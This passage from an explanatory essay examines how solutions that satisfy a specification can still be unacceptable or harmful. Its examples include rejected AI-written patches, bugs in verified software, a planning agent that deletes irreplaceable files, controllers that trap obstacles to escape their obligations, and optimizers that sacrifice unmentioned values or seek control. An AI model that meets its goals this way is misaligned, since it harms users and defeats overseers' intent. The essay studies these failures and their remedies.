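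The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

Even with this allowance, roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Over all the issues, including those where a model failed the tests, the maintainers' adjusted score averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

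Some of the patches the maintainers rejected didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which would make them unacceptable to almost anyone. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's style. Someone who needs to run a script once might accept such code, while a maintainer who has to look after it for years might not. How many satisfying solutions are acceptable therefore depends on who will use the result and for how long.

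Whether meeting the specification suffices may also depend on who judges the result. The human-written patches had passed the tests and a maintainer had once merged them, yet the reviewers rejected about a third. They judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of their objections were probably small. METR attributes part of the gap to subjective judgment. A sufficient specification is hard to write when people disagree about what is acceptable.

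The study has several other limits:

- It covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects.
- The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks while reviewing.
- METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models.
- The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback.

METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the results don't establish a rate for the much stronger models of late 2026. But they show that half of a large set of satisfying solutions can be unacceptable, even when the tests come from real projects.

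Tests can also reject good solutions. METR had maintainers look at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for one of the issues. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that developers often write tests to check one specific change, which can make the tests too strict for grading other solutions to the same problem. A user who only needs one good patch loses little from this, but the tests may understate what a model can do.

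### Programs with proofs

In formal verification, developers write a specification in a formal language, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. The proof can cover every possible input, while tests only check the inputs that somebody thought of. A verified system can still fail because of a specification that is wrong or too weak, an error in code that the proof doesn't cover, or an error in the tools that check the proof. Only a fault in the specification is direct evidence that meeting it wasn't enough.

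Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

| System | In the specification | In the checking tools | In unverified code or its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
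| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified systems and found none in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers coordinate. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports. The researchers advise against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are larger and in wide use, but the proofs do seem to have prevented the errors they were meant to prevent.

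IronFleet's specification had a gap much like the missing rule about Ana's Thursdays. If a user asks the system to add one to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, the counter should still go up by only one. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate handling by changing seven lines. The program still passed verification, so it was a satisfying solution, but it would give wrong results to any application that relied on duplicate handling.

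IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They already knew about it, and they had set out to prove linearizability, which in their view doesn't cover repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues replied that if experts read the property differently, application developers can easily rely on a guarantee that doesn't exist.

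The gap in Chapar was a simple mistake. In an example program, anyone who sees a post announcing a new photo should also be able to see the photo. The check tested for the post a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail. Neither this error nor the one in IronFleet made the existing servers return wrong results, but both could have let a later mistake go undetected.

Most of the other bugs were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network or the disk. For example, Verdi erased its saved data before safely writing the replacement, so a crash at the wrong moment would lose both. One of IronFleet's tools ignored the proof checker's crash message and reported that the program had passed.

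One of the eleven bugs in the last column is harder to classify. Verdi crashed when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof of one function didn't cover how much memory it used, and the function ran out of stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the environment the code ran in, but one could equally call the specification incomplete.

These were three research prototypes, and the researchers were looking for bugs anywhere they could. The counts can't be used to estimate what share of verified programs have sufficient specifications, and there may be gaps that nobody found.

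Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes a longer record, nine years of experience with HACL\*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers have written about 245,000 lines of verified code. Twice they found errors in the specification and had to change both the code and the proofs. More commonly, users found bugs in the unverified parts, which include 1,800 lines of supporting code. Two known specification errors in nine years is a good record for so large a project, although the account is a developer's own and covers only the errors that somebody noticed.

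The record of a newer library, libcrux, is in dispute. Bhargavan, who works at its developer, Cryspen, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in the formal specifications and proofs, and include a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation and a proof of a false statement.

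Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, rejected Bhargavan's statement outright in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reported a total of sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects.

The two sides may partly be talking about different things, since a specification can contain an error even if the code that runs is correct. But users rely on a proof because they trust the specification, so an error there matters even before it causes a failure. Cryspen describes libcrux as a young, pre-release library and publishes a list of the parts it has verified. Neither side's count measures how common such errors are in other verified software.

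AI systems can now write verified programs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a data compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged, so the project's other proofs, which cover the compression methods themselves, matter too.

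To test the library, the article's author had an AI agent run it about 106 million times on malformed and unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere:

- **The file reader.** The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives had no proofs. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) made the program request that much memory and crash.
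- **Lean's own runtime.** To store n bytes, the supporting code that every Lean program uses reserves n + 24. Computers store such numbers in a fixed space, so if n is the largest possible value, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes.

Neither bug was in code that lean-zip's proofs covered. But this kind of testing mainly finds crashes and memory errors, so it can't show that the specification includes everything a user would want.

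In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported a bug in Lean that let a few lines of code pass as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof takes 13 million lines. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and is the kind that the extra checkers for the Riemann proof guard against. Unlike the misstated Erdős problems, the theorem was stated correctly.

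When an AI model writes the specification as well as the program, weak specifications can be a common failure. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a small model that writes programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. In 60 of them, the specification was too weak compared with a reference version, and the program often passed verification anyway. In another 51, the checker couldn't prove that the program met the specification, and in the remaining four, the specification was trivial.

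Those figures cover only failures, so they don't mean that half of the model's specifications were too weak. The researchers could recognize the weak ones because they had a correct program to compare them with. Someone who asks an AI model for a new program usually has no such program to check against.

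## How can a correct solution do harm?

A weak specification does harm only when a solver returns a solution that the specification should have excluded, and that solution passes every check. A plan can change things that the goal doesn't mention, a robot can meet its specification by obstructing everyone else, and a program can reveal a secret through an answer that looks harmless. Researchers have proposed a fix for each problem.

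### Freeing space on a disk

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a case in which a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape.

Suppose a 100 GB disk has 94 GB in use, so the agent has to free more than 4 GB. It can delete any of four items:

| Item | Size | Copy on tape |
|---|---|---|
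| Thesis and its data | 5 GB | No |
| Photos | 6 GB | No |
| Old logs | 3 GB | Yes |
| Installer | 2 GB | Yes |

There are sixteen possible sets of deletions. Deleting nothing, only the logs, or only the installer frees too little space. The other thirteen sets all free enough, but only one of them, deleting just the logs and the installer, keeps both the thesis and the photos. A planner that looks for the shortest plan won't return that set, because deleting the thesis takes one step and deleting the logs and the installer takes two.

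To prevent harm, Weld and Etzioni introduced two kinds of constraint and let the agent take any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies them. They decided against scoring every possible state of the world and having the agent look for the best one, because the agent might have to examine every plan.

The stronger kind is called dont-disturb. Let C be a condition, W₀ the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if

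C holds in W₀ ⇒ C holds in Wⱼ, for every j from 1 to n

where ⇒ means "implies". If C mentions files in general, this must be true for each file separately. For the disk, C is "the file is on tape or still exists". The agent isn't responsible for damage that was there at the start, so it doesn't have to recover a file that somebody deleted last week. Several dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, since a plan with no actions satisfies them all.

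The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. If an action threatens a constraint, the planner has four possible responses:

- Disavow: accept the action because its effect was already true at the start. Deleting a file that no longer exists does no new damage.
- Confront: prevent the harmful effect if it only happens under some condition. Deleting a folder destroys the thesis only if the thesis is in that folder, so the planner can add a step that moves it out first.
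- Evade: let the effect happen, but make sure that it doesn't break the constraint. The planner can copy the thesis to tape before deleting it.
- Refuse: leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

If the planner considers deleting the thesis directly, it can't disavow the effect, because the thesis exists at the start. It can't confront the effect either, because the deletion is unconditional. It has to copy the thesis to tape first or reject the deletion. If it rejects the deletion, it will eventually find the plan that deletes the logs and the installer.

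Now suppose the disk holds only the thesis and the photos, and the tape drive is broken. No safe plan exists, so the agent should turn down the request. Weld and Etzioni give dont-disturb priority over the goal because they intend it for damage so serious that the agent should never cause it. They took the idea from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting people above obeying their orders. APT now treats essential packages much the same way, rejecting a request rather than removing them.

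This would be too strict for ordinary tidiness. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress some files, which is fine as long as it compresses them again afterwards. A weaker constraint, restore(C), covers such cases by applying only to the state at the end of the plan. The goal also takes priority over this constraint. If the agent can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should do so, because the user presumably cares more about the order than about the file.

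The planner handles restore constraints in two stages. It finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up steps and drops any that it can't achieve. If two actions would both reach the goal and only one makes a permanent mess, the planner may choose the messy one in the first stage, before it plans any clean-up. Weld and Etzioni hadn't seen this happen in the cases they investigated, and they point out that most actions on computers and in kitchens are reversible.

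Their method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state and that nothing else changes the world while it acts. It also relies on somebody to write the constraints, so it doesn't protect tape copies if the user forgets about them, as the ward manager forgot about Ana's Thursdays.

### The truck that leaks oil

A planner can also try to limit side effects that nobody has listed. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change that results from carrying out a plan and that the goal didn't explicitly call for. They distinguish three types:

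- A fluent side effect is a change to a single fact. (Planning researchers call a fact that can change a fluent.)
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan, but can't afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's particular way of reaching a goal stops working, even if there is a different way.

In the paper's main example, a robot truck has to reach a factory. It leaks oil onto every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from the tree, the wood and the fountain.

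The truck can also clean as many as three squares. In a better plan, it cleans some on the way, so the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain by a different route. That plan has one goal side effect (the wood) and two policy side effects (the wood and the raccoon's original route).

To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues turn the task into a planning problem in which actions can carry penalties. To minimize fluent side effects, they require every plan, once it reaches the goal, to check off each fact that isn't part of the goal. Checking off a fact adds a penalty of 1 if the plan changed it and nothing otherwise, so the plan with the lowest total penalty changes the fewest of these facts.

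Minimizing goal side effects takes more work. The planner saves the final state, then checks whether each other agent can reach each goal on a list, starting from the saved state each time. Each goal for which it can't find a way adds to the penalty. The user can weight the goals, for example by how likely the next agent is to have each one.

The researchers tested this on the truck problem and on others that they adapted from a planning competition. The totals for ten problems are:

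| What the planner minimized | Facts changed | Other agents' plans blocked (out of 52) | Other agents' goals blocked (out of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent side effects | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Policy side effects | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Goal side effects | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer facts did little to protect the other agents. In the truck problem, the number of changed facts fell from 17 to 13, but the animals still couldn't reach any of their three goals. In another problem, the plan that changed the fewest facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Counting changes treats every fact as equally important, and the results were much better when the planner accounted for what other agents might want to do.

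Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning, which took about half a second. The methods also scaled badly. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one problem without changing the task, the time needed to find the plan with the fewest fluent side effects rose from 7 seconds to 164.

These are small, artificial problems, and Klassen and colleagues say the results depend heavily on the details of each one. They wrote the lists of other agents' goals by hand, and a plan that protects the goals on a list may sacrifice goals that aren't on it. The method also considers only what somebody could do immediately after the plan ends and doesn't cover agents who act at the same time.

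### Why hand-built models hid the problem

The planner can keep the animals' routes clear only because the model contains facts about oil. Most planning models contain little beyond what the task needs. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that this is why planning researchers seldom had to worry about incomplete goals. The same people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so the goal covered the parts of the model that mattered to them. Side effects outside the model, such as the scratched table in the earlier blocks example, didn't show up in the plans.

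Programs can now learn planning models from data, and the person who sets the goal may know little about the learned model. The paper describes several ways this could lead to incomplete goals. The user may not think of a side effect, may not know that the model has a fact for it, or may misunderstand what a fact means, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". The model may lack the fact, or wrongly show the side effect as impossible. People without training may also expect the planner to apply common sense, as a human assistant would.

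If a learned model happens to include facts about scratches, a planner can also use it to avoid scratching the table, even though the user never mentioned scratches.

This position paper doesn't measure how often people write incomplete goals for either kind of model, but its account of the past is plausible. The standard competition problems are designed as if the goal states everything anybody wants, so a planner's success on them is no evidence that real users' goals are complete.

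### The coach and the door

The plans so far assume that nothing else happens while they run. Other programs, such as the controller of a lift or a patrol robot, have to keep responding to events. In reactive synthesis, the user specifies how such a controller should behave, and a program constructs one that meets the specification whatever its environment does. The environment is everything outside the controller, including people and other machines.

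Most tasks are impossible in some environments. A robot can't patrol two rooms if the door between them never opens. The user therefore adds assumptions about the environment, and the specification takes the form

assumptions → guarantees

where the arrow means "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". Logically, this is false in only one of four cases:

| | Guarantees hold | Guarantees fail |
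|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | Satisfied | Violated |
| Assumptions fail | Satisfied | Satisfied |

If a controller can make one of its specification's assumptions false, it can satisfy the specification without doing its job, as *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) warned.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises a team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win the match, or by injuring one of the team's own players in the last few minutes.

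They also give the example of a controller that must grant requests. The user assumes that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before getting a grant. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant at the next step. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification because, after one request, the environment must break an assumption by either repeating the request too early or no longer making requests.

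Many synthesis tools use the GR(1) format, which partly closes this loophole. If a guarantee can fail at a definite moment, the controller must keep it at least until the environment breaks an assumption of the same type. In the example, the controller breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any assumption, so GR(1) rules that controller out. But if the user only requires that each request gets a grant eventually, a grant is never late, and the controller can again do nothing.

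*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that has to patrol two rooms. The user assumes that the door between them always eventually reopens, and that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but together they let the robot stop in front of the closed door and stay there. The door then can't open, which violates the first assumption, so the robot no longer has to patrol.

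The user could fix this case by allowing the door to stay shut while the robot is in the way. Ehlers and colleagues argue that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that a user who has to list them all gains little from automatic synthesis. If the user instead drops the assumption that the door opens, no controller can guarantee the patrol.

Existing tools do produce controllers like this. The researchers used one tool to generate a controller for a robot that patrols between two places on a 15-by-8 grid shared with a moving obstacle. They assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away if it had been next to the robot for a long time. When the obstacle was in a corner, the controller often sent the robot to trap it there instead of going to its goal. The obstacle then couldn't move away, so the assumption failed.

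The algorithm produces this behaviour because it treats waiting for something to happen and preventing it from happening as equally good ways to win, even though only one of them completes the task.

### Leaving the environment a way out

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, add a requirement that they call non-conflictingness. At every point, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its assumptions about what has to keep happening. Let L be the set of infinite runs that are possible with the controller, and let L_A be the set of runs in which those assumptions hold. The requirement is

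pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ L_A)

where pfx means the set of all finite beginnings of the runs. In other words, however a run has begun, it can still turn into one in which the assumptions hold. The original specification still applies, so in that case the guarantees hold too.

Their example is a maze with six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Robot's goal | Passage | Obstacle's goal |
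| Lower row | Obstacle's goal (it starts here) | Passage | Robot's goal (it starts here) |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. The robot has to keep visiting both of its goals. The obstacle is another robot, which the user assumes will keep visiting both of its own goals.

A standard GR(1) tool called slugs returned a controller that waits for the obstacle to go to the upper row, moves the robot into the lower left cell and leaves it there forever. The obstacle can never visit that cell again, so the assumption fails. If the obstacle doesn't move immediately, the robot may park in the passage instead. With the new algorithm, the robot waits for the obstacle to go up and reach its goal on the right, then goes up to its own goal on the left. They return to the lower row in the same way and repeat this indefinitely.

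The researchers compared the two algorithms on mazes of different sizes. The number of states measures how large the controller is:

| Columns × rows | States, standard | States, new | Time, standard | Time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | 1,401 | under 1 s | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 21 s | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | 2,144 | under 1 s | 4 s |
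| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | under 1 s | 32 s |

In all five mazes, the standard algorithm's controller blocked the obstacle. These controllers were also much smaller and quicker to compute, so a user who picked the simplest correct controller, or the quickest to compute, would have picked one that blocks the obstacle.

In a second version of the mazes, the obstacle could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot could not block it. The standard algorithm then returned controllers that performed the task. For the maze with 20 rows, its controller had 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the new algorithm's. This suggests that the standard algorithm could solve the task, but that its controllers took the shortcut whenever the specification allowed it.

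Ehlers and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar repair, which also requires that the environment always remain able to meet the assumptions made about it. On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the repair increased total computing time from about 28 seconds to 464.

Both repairs only require that the environment has some way to continue, but the environment may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that has to return to the lower left cell to recharge its battery before it can go to its upper goal. The obstacle can't get back to its charger because the robot is in the passage, waiting for it to reach the upper right cell. The model doesn't include the battery, so the algorithm treats the obstacle's route to the upper goal as open.

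The requirement also sets no time limit. A robot can block a corridor for an hour and still meet it, as long as it eventually lets people through. For some specifications, no non-conflicting controller exists. Majumdar and colleagues leave for future work the problem of finding a controller that interferes as little as possible.

Some checks look for the problem in the specification itself. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on robot controllers, describes a test of whether a controller could force an assumption to fail. The test also shows whether the controller could do this from every permitted start or only from some later situation. The test warns the user before the robot moves, but the user still has to decide what to change.

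An assumption can also fail without the controller causing it. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system whose specification assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system may stop serving all of them and still meet its specification. Non-conflictingness doesn't prevent this, because the controller didn't make the assumption fail. Bloem and colleagues therefore want controllers that let the environment meet the assumptions and also work as well as possible when the assumptions fail. They reviewed a range of methods and found that each fell short in at least one respect.

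Testing is a weak safeguard against blocking, because a single run can't show whether a controller is non-conflicting. Suppose the obstacle in the small maze never leaves its first cell, and the robot waits on the other side. The run would look the same whether the controller would have let the obstacle through or blocked it if it had moved.

### A secret in an acceptable answer

Secrecy is another property that a single output can't show. Let h be a secret bit, and let v be a variable that everyone can see. The specification is "set v to 0 or 1". A program that always sets v to 0 satisfies it, and so does a program that copies h into v. In the refinement calculus, an implementer may discard permitted outcomes, as copying h does. But anyone who knows how that program works can read the secret from v.

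Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, calls this the refinement paradox and traces it to a 1988 paper by J. Jacob. Suppose the ward's scheduling program can read staff medical records, and returns ABAC if Ana has passed a confidential health check and BABC if she hasn't. Either roster would be acceptable, but a colleague who knows how the program chooses between them could work out Ana's result from the roster on the noticeboard.

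The harm comes from the connection between v and h, which a set of values of v can't represent. Treating the choice as demonic doesn't help, because both permitted values of v, 0 and 1, are acceptable, so S ⊆ A holds even in the worst case. If the whole program counts as the output, however, S ⊆ A fails, because the program that copies h is a satisfying solution that the user wouldn't accept. The specification is then incomplete.

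To rule out such programs, Morgan keeps track of a set called the shadow. It contains every value that h could have, as far as an observer can tell from the program's text and the visible variables. Suppose h is a secret number from 0 to 3:

| Program | What the observer sees | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Set v to 0 | 0 | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| Set v to 0 if h is even and 1 if it is odd | 0 or 1 | {0, 2} or {1, 3} |
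| Copy h into v | The value of h | Only that value |

A larger shadow means the observer knows less. Under Morgan's new definition, one program refines another only if, for each of its outcomes, the original has an outcome with the same v and h and a shadow no larger. For the secret bit, "set v to 0 or 1" leaves the shadow at {0, 1}, while copying h shrinks it to {0} or {1}, so copying is no longer a valid refinement. Refinements that involve only visible variables work as before.

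The new definition requires pessimistic assumptions about the observer. Consider a program that copies h into v and then sets v to 0. It looks safe to anyone who only considers the final value. Morgan shows why it has to count as a leak:

1. Add a third step that sets v to any value at all.
2. The third step overwrites the 0, so a developer can delete the step that sets v to 0.
3. "Any value at all" includes the value v already has, so the developer can replace the third step with one that does nothing.
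4. What remains is a program that copies h into v.

Each of these changes is an ordinary refinement that a developer should be free to make. If the original program were safe, the last one would have to be safe too, but it clearly isn't. Morgan therefore assumes that the observer remembers every value that v has had. A similar argument shows that the observer must also be able to see which branch ran. A developer can exempt part of a program from these assumptions, but can't then refine that part step by step.

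Morgan applies the method to a problem called oblivious transfer. Alice has two messages, and Bob chooses one. Bob should receive that message and learn nothing about the other, and Alice shouldn't find out which one he chose. The simplest program sends Bob both messages and lets him keep the one he wants. This is correct under the old definition of refinement, since Bob gets the right message, but incorrect under the new one, because he can read the other message too. Morgan then derives cryptographer Ronald Rivest's protocol, which masks the messages with random strings, and shows that Bob learns no more from it than the specification allows.

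Morgan's version of the method doesn't cover loops, parallel programs, or probability. Omitting probability matters because the shadow records only which values are possible. Suppose a program copied the secret bit 99 times out of 100 and flipped it otherwise. Both values would remain possible, so a shadow of this kind would stay at {0, 1}, even though an observer could guess the bit with near certainty.

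The method also requires someone to mark which variables are secret. If nobody on the ward realizes that the scheduling program can read medical records, nobody will mark Ana's health check as secret, and a program that leaks it will still count as a valid refinement.

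## Does stronger search make gaps in a specification worse?

Even weak search can expose a gap in a specification. The agent that deleted a thesis to free disk space needed only a one-step plan. Several writers on the risks of advanced AI argue that stronger search makes gaps more dangerous because it reaches solutions the user would never have considered. Most of their arguments concern machines that look for the best solution, so they don't apply directly to a solver that may stop at the first satisfying one.

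### The burning building

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an Outcome Pump, a device containing a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you specify heads and then flip a coin, you will see heads. You can also make some outcomes more likely than others by giving them a lower chance of a reset.

In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't reach her. You set the device so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A note added in 2024 explains that the argument is about how complex human values are, not whether an AI could understand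 them.

In the story, you ask for as much distance as possible. Suppose you had only asked for your mother to be at least 30 metres away within ten minutes. The device would then pick at random from the futures that meet this condition, so the result would depend on how common each kind of future was to begin with. Say firefighters would carry her out in 1 in 100 ordinary futures, and the gas main would explode in 1 in 100,000.

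| Request | Chance of a rescue without the device | Chance of an explosion without the device | Chance of an explosion with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 metres away | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| As far away as possible | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| At least 30 metres away, with no firefighters nearby | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

(The second row assumes that the device favours the greater distance of an explosion by a factor of 100,000.) A plain condition is much safer than a request for the maximum if there is a fairly common, ordinary way to meet it, but without firefighters the two are equally dangerous.

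Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on the device being able to bring about anything physically possible. A Sudoku solver can only fill in a grid, so its specification doesn't need to include a whole morality.

### Bostrom and Russell on powerful search

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument about software in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). A user gives a program a formal criterion of success, and the program searches until it finds a solution that meets it. Bostrom accepts that present-day programs of this kind are safe tools, but expects the danger to begin when search methods become extremely powerful and general. The program might then find a solution the user never intended, or take harmful steps during the search, such as acquiring more computers.

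Even simple search can produce surprising solutions. Bostrom recounts an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal) without a capacitor. Its circuit worked as a radio receiver and picked up the signal from nearby computers, which met the criterion, but only in that laboratory.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a reason to expect bad surprises from optimization in particular. If an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose a planner minimizes a van's delivery time and nobody has mentioned fuel. Driving faster always saves some time, so the planner will burn as much fuel as the engine allows. This happens often rather than always, because the planner has no reason to push a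 variable to an extreme if it doesn't affect delivery time, such as the radio's volume.

### A theorem about omitted variables

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's claim about a robot that works for a human. They assume that:

- The world has L attributes, and the human always prefers more of each.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up.
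- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The robot's objective mentions only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it always rises with each of those.
- The robot eventually pushes the objective as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could improve the objective by lowering an unmentioned attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one.

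Their example is a system that recommends content. The human's utility is the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The robot's objective counts only revenue and engagement. If the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and can't go below zero, one possible course is:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
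|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective improves throughout, but utility first rises, then falls below its starting level. A weaker optimizer that stopped partway would have left the human better off.

The first theorem doesn't imply that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal". For example, if the human's utility were the sum of the only two attributes, and the only constraint were that this sum couldn't exceed 10, the robot could move everything from one attribute to the other without reducing the human's utility.

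Their second theorem gives the condition under which loss is certain. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Here that roughly means that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction without making the state infeasible or worse than u. If the condition holds and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, full optimization will push utility down to u or below, however low u is. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the condition holds, because each further gain in revenue is then worth less relative to the diversity lost.

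An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate step. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 100 for reaching the real goal but must then wait 1,000 steps before trying again, for an average of about 0.1 per step. If it mistakenly also earns 5 every time it stays at the intermediate step, it gets the highest average reward by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

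### When any score above a threshold will do

A solver that accepts any satisfying solution violates the last assumption in the list, because it doesn't maximize anything. Suppose the recommender only needs a combined score of at least 10 for revenue and engagement. The balanced state with four scores of 5 qualifies, so the solver doesn't have to sacrifice diversity or well-being.

Nothing protects them either, since scores of 5, 5, 0 and 0 also qualify. Their utility is 10, below the optimizer's 14.1. An optimizer at least spends the resources it frees on something the user asked for, while a satisfying solution can waste those resources.

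A high threshold can also force the same extremes as optimization. If the user asks for a combined score of at least 14, revenue and engagement must take up at least 98 of the 100 available units. That leaves at most 2 for diversity and well-being combined, whatever solver the user runs.

Stuart Armstrong makes a related point in *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. An AI system could make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. If its target is 15, it seems to have no use for the last two plans. But suppose it loses points according to the square of its distance from 15. Its expected score is then

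−(variance of output) − (average output − 15)²

An efficient factory with an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −4. If controlling its suppliers cut the standard deviation to 0.1, the score would rise to −0.01, so the system would still gain from more control.

This argument is also about maximizing a score. The efficient factory probably already qualifies if the user accepts at least a 95% chance of getting 10 to 20 widgets, but perhaps only plans with much more control would meet a demand for 99.9999% certainty.

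*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues, against Russell, that extreme values are likely only if a system knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty can make an extreme plan a bad bet, but in Armstrong's example it is the system's reason for seeking control. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on what the objective rewards.

### A bound for a random pick

If a solver picks at random among the satisfying solutions, an upper bound on the expected harm is easy to calculate. Each candidate gets a harm score of zero or more. Let N be the number of candidates, H their average harm, and p the share that satisfy the specification.

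The total harm of all the candidates is NH. The satisfying ones can't account for more than that, because none of the others has a harm below zero. There are pN satisfying solutions, so their average harm is at most

NH / pN = H / p

Suppose there are a billion candidates, of which 1,000 would be disasters with a harm of 1 and the rest would do none. The average harm is then one millionth. If one candidate in a thousand satisfies the specification, there are a million satisfying solutions. Even if all 1,000 disasters are among them, a random pick from those solutions leads to disaster one time in a thousand.

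The guarantee gets weaker as satisfying solutions get rarer:

| Share of candidates that satisfy the specification | Satisfying solutions | Highest possible risk from a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
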